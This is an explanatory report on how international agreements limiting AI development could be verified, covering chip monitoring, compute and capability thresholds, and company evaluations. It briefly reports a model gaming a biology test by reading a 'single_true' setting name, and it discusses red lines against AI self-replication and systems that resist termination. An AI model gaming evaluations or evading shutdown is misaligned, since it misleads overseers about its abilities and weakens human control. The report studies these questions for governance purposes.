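*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes changing the site itself. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to answer questions. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The site could then answer questions efficiently but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the chips. It is one of the more promising ideas because it makes lawful and forbidden work physically different.

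*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining technical checks with whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually provide evidence without the others.

| Method | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Yes, according to Scher and Thiergart | Foreigners must enter the site |
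| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Yes, and partly in use, according to Ansari | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Nearly, according to Baker and colleagues | Nobody knows how well they would work |
| Network taps and sensors | No, they need research and testing | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Attested records from the chips | No, they need 18 months to four years of development and about four more to spread, in estimates Ansari cites | Older chips may need replacing |

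*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, proposes a device that would tap a cluster's network traffic and process it in a way both sides could trust, but the device is still a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

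Inspectors could also check that chips are still in a building without entering it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers asking a buyer, at short notice, to send chips back, and classes this method as novel and somewhat less invasive than a visit.

Experts disagree about how much states could verify today. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation now but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and a further data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. The two groups differ mostly in their political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments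 badly want an agreement, while Harack and colleagues assume that governments will use AI for military and intelligence work and insist on keeping it secret. Early inspections therefore depend on a kind of access that states have usually refused.

### Monitoring and spying

Daley argues that improving the technology could make this problem worse. He considers a deliberately demanding agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both countries can keep training, but each gets warning of what the other is doing, which could be useful if neither is sure of keeping a lead.

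To check a declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same information could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and which sites support its armed forces. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and Daley thinks AI intensifies it. Better software for detecting a forbidden run would also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of short compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store them and analyse them again years later with better tools.

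Daley expects these pressures to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying releases less data, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. The test-ban negotiations give this some support, because politicians could always cite a hypothetical hidden explosion as a reason for more inspection. Daley's argument is untested, because nobody has yet tried to run an AI agreement of this kind.

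Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Engineers would design the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would also test whether someone could piece together secrets by asking many narrow questions. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley admits it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined state.

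Daley also wants American and Chinese specialists to test the tools together before their governments adopt fixed positions. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so he proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Joint tests seem worthwhile even if filterability is only partly achievable, because both governments would at least be arguing about the same measurements.

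His most practical warning is that monitors cannot undo a forbidden run if they discover it only after the owner has trained and copied the model. The checks therefore have to work while the chips are running.

### Dodge and Hochberg's objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States down and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also consider verification impossible, because one model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day with no visible change in anyone's inventory. In their view, chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They would rather deny China chips, chip-making machines and cloud access.

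According to a note at the end of the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this passage on verification, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

The technical claim is too sweeping. It is right about model weights, which anyone can copy, and about what people do with a finished model. But the bookkeeping proposals would measure chip time, and Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address each difficulty they identified, although many of the tools do not exist yet. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They cite a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling like this would weaken a treaty, but it also weakens export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could use export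 controls to test the tools that a later agreement would need.

The political objection is stronger. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so better sensors would not have helped. Daley, who favours monitoring, concedes that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI would have little reason to give its rival warning. Verification can reduce the advantage of cheating only when governments want an agreement and are willing to respond to a violation.

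### Training in several places

Developers can split a single training run between data centres, each of which trains on part of the data and regularly exchanges its results with the others. The sites need fast connections, and the exchanges take time. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, so this was already possible for leading systems.

Evidence about how far apart the sites can be is weaker. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that a Chinese network opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities, with a claimed 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl works in the data-centre business, and the claim concerns the network rather than any particular large model trained on it. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant sites with little loss,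 because they want a verification plan that would still work if this happened.

Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal. A ban would give a cheating state a reason to spread the work across many sites, even if that slowed training, so it would be risky to judge the danger only from how companies train models today. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips first and looking for secret buildings second. Chips have to be made in a factory and kept somewhere, even when a training run is spread across many sites.

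Rules on other kinds of AI work would be even harder to tie to large sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would let monitored chips run existing models but not carry out large-scale training. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors would need to cover virtually every relevant cluster to have high confidence in their checks.

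Some data centres may eventually be placed in orbit. Morales reports in *China unifies tech sector to build grid-free orbiting satellite AI data centers* that Beijing has brought chip and satellite companies together to build them, in competition with SpaceX. These are plans, and it is unclear whether they make economic sense. A large orbital data centre would be easy to notice, because matching the power of Colossus 2 would take more than two square kilometres of solar panels, assuming constant sunlight and 30 per cent efficiency. But its work would be harder to check than on the ground, because the Outer Space Treaty gives nobody the right to look inside a satellite, and inspectors could not walk in and count the chips.

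### Making a place by agreement

Governments could also create the boundary themselves, by agreeing to allow large training runs only at declared sites. Nuclear arms control offers precedents. In 1974, the superpowers agreed to count any nuclear explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I, a later nuclear arms treaty, let inspectors stay at certain facilities around the clock and check every vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.

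If the rule covered only training, the owner of an undeclared cluster could say that its chips were just answering customers' questions. Inspectors would again have to find out what the chips were doing. A stricter rule would require every large cluster to be at a declared site. An undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was running, just as any banned missile violated the INF Treaty. The stricter rule would be clearer but would cover far more lawful computing.

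Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing such a system into three tasks: monitoring the chips at known sites, sending new chips only to those sites, and finding any chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the third task to fail first as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would mainly have to search for chips made before the agreement. An early agreement would therefore help, since each year without one adds untracked chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover legal and political obstacles, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

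Iran's duty to declare its nuclear activities did not reveal its hidden work, but it made the violation easier to establish afterwards. Inspectors were already visiting Iran's declared sites when an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed secret ones in 2002. The inspectors then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

The main burden of declared sites would fall on armed forces and intelligence agencies, which also want AI chips. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. That would work for a company training a commercial model in the desert, but it would be much harder for an agency that wants its most secret data and its most capable models in the same building. Governments could exempt military computing, but that would leave out the sites that worry their rivals most.

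## Training-compute thresholds as the limit

A rule that confines large training runs to declared sites still has to define "large". Most proposals use a compute threshold, and legislators in Europe and the United States have put such thresholds into law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on training-compute thresholds. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

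MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be preferable to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be impossible to contain. They can calculate the training compute beforehand. Compute also correlates reasonably well with ability and rises with cost, and outsiders could check it by monitoring chips.

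California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets similar criteria. Officials must review the threshold every year and aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the recitals of the European Union's AI Act, the explanatory passages at the front, developers should also know before they finish a model that it will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

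Compute is still a proxy. Another recital, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

### The numbers so far

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the European threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had that figure in September 2026. California chose 10^26 operations, as did New York in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier Californian bill, summarised in the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, combined 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

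| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish a report on each new model, and large companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Enacted September 2025 |
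| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| MIRI draft, monitored runs | 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, banned runs | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Nobody may carry out the training | Proposal |

The highest of these thresholds is 10,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from their different purposes, since a threshold that triggers paperwork can reasonably differ from one that triggers a ban. But the two American laws and the European one all impose duties on developers, and their thresholds still differ by a factor of ten.

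All the thresholds are powers of ten. Round numbers are easier to agree on than others, but negotiators have several powers of ten to choose from. They are like Schelling's couple, separated in a store with three lost-and-found desks and no obvious one to meet at. California and New York both use 10^26, but this is weak evidence that the number stands out, because New York's definition copies California's almost word for word.

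If governments copy one another's thresholds, one number might eventually stand out, much as old provincial boundaries came to stand out through use. California's law encourages such copying by requiring officials to consider thresholds used elsewhere. So far, legislatures have set these thresholds to get companies to disclose more, and a government negotiating a ban would have little reason to adopt them.

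### Why 10^24?

MIRI argues for a low threshold mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors at predicting text fall as developers train it with more compute, but someone would still have to connect those errors to dangerous abilities in the real world. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommends braking.

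Its researchers also thought leading models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, although they did not believe those models were yet dangerous in the relevant sense. They expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time developers would get more from the same compute. They therefore set the ban's threshold slightly below two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using these and other existing models. A new training run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars.

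These are good reasons for a low threshold but not for 10^24 FLOP specifically, since they would also support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. It describes the ban as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. The lower threshold is a further gamble that 10^22 FLOP would not be enough even with illegally developed algorithms.

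A low threshold is also harder to police. MIRI calculates that a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the smallest its agreement would monitor, would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 10^15 operations a second from each chip. At that speed:

| Training run | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | 2 years |
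| 10^22 FLOP | 16 | 1 week |

A building with 100,000 chips is easy to find, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor a cluster of 16. Someone with one hidden 16-chip cluster would need to run it for two years to break the ban, but could pass the lower threshold in a week. MIRI chose to give ease of monitoring little weight, which is consistent with its view of the danger. A government worried mainly about a rival's cheating might prefer a higher threshold that it could check.

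### How the line drifts

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, an ability that first took C operations takes C/r^t operations after t years.

Ho and colleagues estimated r at about 3 in 2024, in work that MIRI cites, and Epoch AI estimated it at about 6 in December 2025. MIRI's researchers think more recent data show a much faster decline than Ho and colleagues found, at least for catch-up progress, in which a developer repeats what someone else has already achieved. The table applies these rates to an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP. The last row uses an invented rate to show the effect of a much faster decline.

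| Annual reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 20-fold (illustrative) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |

At the lowest of these rates, it would take a little over two years before a model below the European threshold could match one that had only just counted as a frontier model in California. At the 6-fold rate, it would take about 15 months. After three years, the two rates give compute requirements that differ by a factor of eight, so negotiators would have to argue about how fast a threshold should fall before they could write a falling one into the treaty.

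The calculation holds only if one rate applies to every ability and stays constant, and neither is certain. A shortcut that makes a model better at mathematics may do little for its knowledge of biology, and the easiest improvements may run out. The estimates also apply to a world where thousands of people are free to work on better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues would address this by restricting the research as well. Monitored training runs could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. If this worked, the threshold would remain meaningful for much longer. But the threshold, which is easy to state, would then depend on research restrictions that are much harder to define and check, because a better algorithm can be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head.

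### Other ways to gain ability

A model can also perform better if it does more computation when people use it. It might write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and performs about two operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, it produces. Generating a thousand tokens would take about 2 × 10^14 operations, and generating a million would take about 2 × 10^17. The longer attempt might solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but neither would add to the model's training compute.

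MIRI acknowledges that it is uncertain how the computation used to run a model affects its performance. Its draft agreement would still let people run models made before the agreement, so they could use more computation on each question without crossing any threshold. An agreement could limit this too, but only by restricting how people use their chips after training.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is a form of distillation. The small model inherits some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Legislators have handled this in different ways:

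- In the EU, developers must add the compute used for the original model to that of a distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This applies to models derived from an original that took more than 10^23 FLOP.
- New York's 2025 text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* describes, but the definition in the 2026 amendment does not mention distillation.
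- California counts later changes that a developer makes to an existing model, and its definition does not mention distillation either.

The European approach is the most sensible in principle, because it counts the compute that produced the ability. It would be hard to apply to a company that trains on answers from a rival's model, because the company may not know how much compute the rival used.

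Even for ordinary training, a threshold depends on which operations count. California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU counts only floating-point ones. Read literally, the EU text would let a developer stay under the threshold by training with integers, much as the German army once avoided the ban on gas projectiles by releasing the gas from canisters. Negotiators could easily fix this, and they could also decide how to count operations at different levels of precision.

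OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 is generally more capable, but Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute. OpenAI did not publish the figure for either model. One pair of models does not refute the general relationship between compute and ability, which holds best when methods stay similar. But a government that ranked these two by training compute alone would probably have been more concerned about GPT-4.5, the less capable model.

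### Revising the threshold

Thresholds can become outdated, so the laws provide for revising them. The European Commission can amend the EU figure through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the law gives it, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" (ai-act-law.eu). In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, may also recommend updates. SB 1047 would have given a state body the power to set the number itself from 2027.

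The two European reasons for revising the threshold can support opposite changes. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes compute cheaper, so more companies with ordinary models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. In AGORA's copy of the Californian law, officials must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which fits the second concern better. If the frontier moved up to 10^28 FLOP, a reviewer could reasonably recommend a higher threshold, even though models trained with 10^26 FLOP would have become more dangerous in the meantime.

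An agreement to prevent dangerous abilities would usually need to lower the threshold, which is harder between rivals than within one country. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. If either could block a reduction, the country that gained more from better algorithms would have a reason to delay it.

Another reply is that compute should trigger scrutiny rather than settle whether a model is allowed. The EU, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also put a model below that line in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A badly chosen number then does less damage, since officials can still act on a dangerous model that falls below it. But under an international agreement of this kind, someone would have to examine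 the models, so the threshold would no longer let governments avoid arguing about what models can do.

Negotiators routinely agree on arbitrary numbers, as defenders of thresholds can also point out. Nixon and Brezhnev chose 150 kilotons in 1974 with no natural reason to prefer it to 140. But a kiloton was the same amount of explosive energy in 1990 as in 1974, whereas governments that agreed on 10^26 FLOP would have to renegotiate the limit every year or two to keep the same abilities out of reach.

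### A shrinking time to respond

Growing compute could weaken an agreement even if no new algorithms appeared. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause work on more capable AI but keep installing chips. A country that later resumes the work in secret can then use more compute and progress faster, which leaves its rival less time to notice and react.

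In the main example, the follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If both kinds of progress have constant rates, the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it was six months behind.

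In the full model, which adds growth, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. After a 24-month pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to comply. He assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

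2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This works out to mw ≥ 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from having an agreement instead of a race. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, a deal needs a response time of at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

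| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed a month | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

After 18.9 months of pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. From then on, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's benefit to either country.

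That date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which a deal can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

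Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them, so the 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation of a dangerous race, a deal can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a deal fails because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, which removes the threat that deters cheating.

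Other assumptions make the example more favourable to an agreement than real conditions might be. Monitoring never produces a false alarm, and the example includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the central obstacle. Deterrence is also a weak standard, because a country that cheated at the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. It refrains only because the gamble is no better than complying.

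One assumption has the opposite effect and may overstate what the follower gains by cheating. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but in Gan's simulation a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow and on more compute making cheating faster. A threshold that limits training runs but not chips therefore lets countries build up the means to break it quickly. In Gan's model, the response time would stop shrinking if the number of chips stopped growing, but a cap on chips would also restrict ordinary uses of AI.

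### When the limit ends

A government may be more willing to accept a limit if it knows how the limit could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a paper for a July workshop, examines this idea for an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap compute. The parties would raise the cap each time they met a condition in the agreement, and a high enough cap would end the agreement in practice.

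Finke judges possible conditions by whether they reflect the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell that the parties have met them (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and how well similar clauses have worked before (precedent).

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit continues unless all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
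| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

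Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition, but it has little precedent. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets specific criteria for ending it completely. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, for example, was to last 15 years and had a withdrawal clause like the one in the 1963 test ban, but with six months' notice.

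A fixed date for lifting the limit is simple, but it gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the day after. An absence of incidents is easy to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. The absence of incidents would also provide little evidence about more powerful models that nobody had been allowed to build.

Finke therefore combines several approaches. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The plan borrows from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they knew what measures they needed, but the AI limit would apply from the start.

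A country could leave earlier with four months' notice. That is how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, and Finke wants the parties to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

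The five-year term is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the two proposals are not directly comparable. Gan considers a complete pause in capability research, while Finke expects AI to keep improving under a compute cap through better data and algorithms. An unchanged cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could, after five years, match a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, or 243 times as much. At a sixfold rate, it could match one that would have taken 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 7,776 times as much. The limit would loosen this much without a vote by the parties, while the new organisation was still working out when relaxing it would be safe.

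## Capability thresholds as the limit

A capability threshold applies to any model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, however its developer got there, so it would not loosen over time as a fixed compute cap does. A threshold such as "able to help a novice make a known biological weapon" describes the same danger whether training took 10^26 FLOP or a thousandth of that. It would also cover small distilled models and models that improve by computing for longer on each question. A very large model with no dangerous abilities would remain legal.

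### Red lines proposed to states

In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign with more than 300 prominent supporters, urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. Some of its examples concern how people use AI. Others concern what a system can do:

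| Subject | What states would prohibit |
|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | The "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | The "deployment of AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" |
| Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" |
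| Termination | Developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost" |

The verbs in these rules matter as much as "emplace" did in the seabed treaty. A company could build a cyber-attack model and use it in its own offices without breaking the first rule, because it would not have released the model. "Facilitate" could cover almost any good chemistry tutor. The campaign offers these rules only as illustrations and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

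One of its more detailed cyber criteria is that a model finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. A threshold like this can also shift. If defenders got better tools, the same model might become legal.

The campaign says the same six subjects, including offensive cyber capabilities and help with biological or chemical weapons, came up independently at each of its workshops. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the campaign convened the workshops itself and people can agree on a list of subjects without agreeing on how much capability is too much.

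### Two companies' thresholds

The campaign wants states to build on thresholds that AI companies already use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have set similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a person |
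| Anthropic | CB-1: gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon | CB-2: can replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its Mythos 5.1 model, "with some uncertainty", and had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July 2026.

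The distinction between known and new weapons is conspicuous enough that it might serve as a focal point. It concerns a kind of weapon, so nobody has to choose a number. The higher thresholds still differ, because a model could help an expert a great deal without being able to replace one. Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold, which, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, used to describe helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing and now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads more like a higher bar. A government under pressure could change a treaty in the same way and also call it a clarification.

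### How a company decides

A verdict on a model's ability depends on a set of tests, a setup, a pass mark and somebody's judgement. The setup is everything around the model during the test, such as its instructions, tools and time limit, and the software that passes information to it (the harness).

OpenAI used four tests for its lower biological threshold. In one, a model answers 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. The 36 virologists who took this test averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31 per cent, roughly what the best fifth of them achieved.

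| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer correctly. Using that column changes the third test from a fail to a pass, so Astra passed three of the four tests. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

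The pass marks for the higher threshold have a weaker basis. OpenAI says that setting one "is difficult" for three of the four tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. One of these three tests asks the model to predict how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals. The pass mark is 0.75, and the best version of Astra scored 0.45. Astra fell short on all four tests, so the exact marks made no difference this time, but they would matter a great deal for a model that scored 0.70.

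These tests are proxies too, since predicting which viruses enter which cells is much easier than designing a weapon. They track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they have other problems. OpenAI retired one test partly because some versions of the model, which could read a setting with "single_true" in its name, had worked out that each question had a single right answer.

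In February 2026, Anthropic began to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a page of outside notes on the company's evaluation of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The notes add that the verdict on that model involved judgement calls because the model had reached the top of many of the tests.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

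Under OpenAI's cyber threshold, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws, which are unknown to the people who could fix them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its then-unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the definite finding on 1 September.

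In between, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test. This one used 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

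This is good evidence that the model is dangerous. Whether it meets the definition depends on how "many" is interpreted, and the detailed examples OpenAI published concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI had no reason to dispute the classification because it was applying its own rule to its own product, but a government accused of breaking a treaty could argue for months about what "many" means.

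The finding also did not prevent the model's release. OpenAI delayed parts of its development, restarted a large training run on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September with its most advanced cyber abilities reserved for selected testers. The threshold triggered safeguards. States could use one in the same way, but they would then have to agree on which models needed safeguards and which safeguards were good enough.

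### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score compares the player's number of moves with the number people needed. It does not test for anything dangerous, but it shows how much a setup can affect the results.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

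| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
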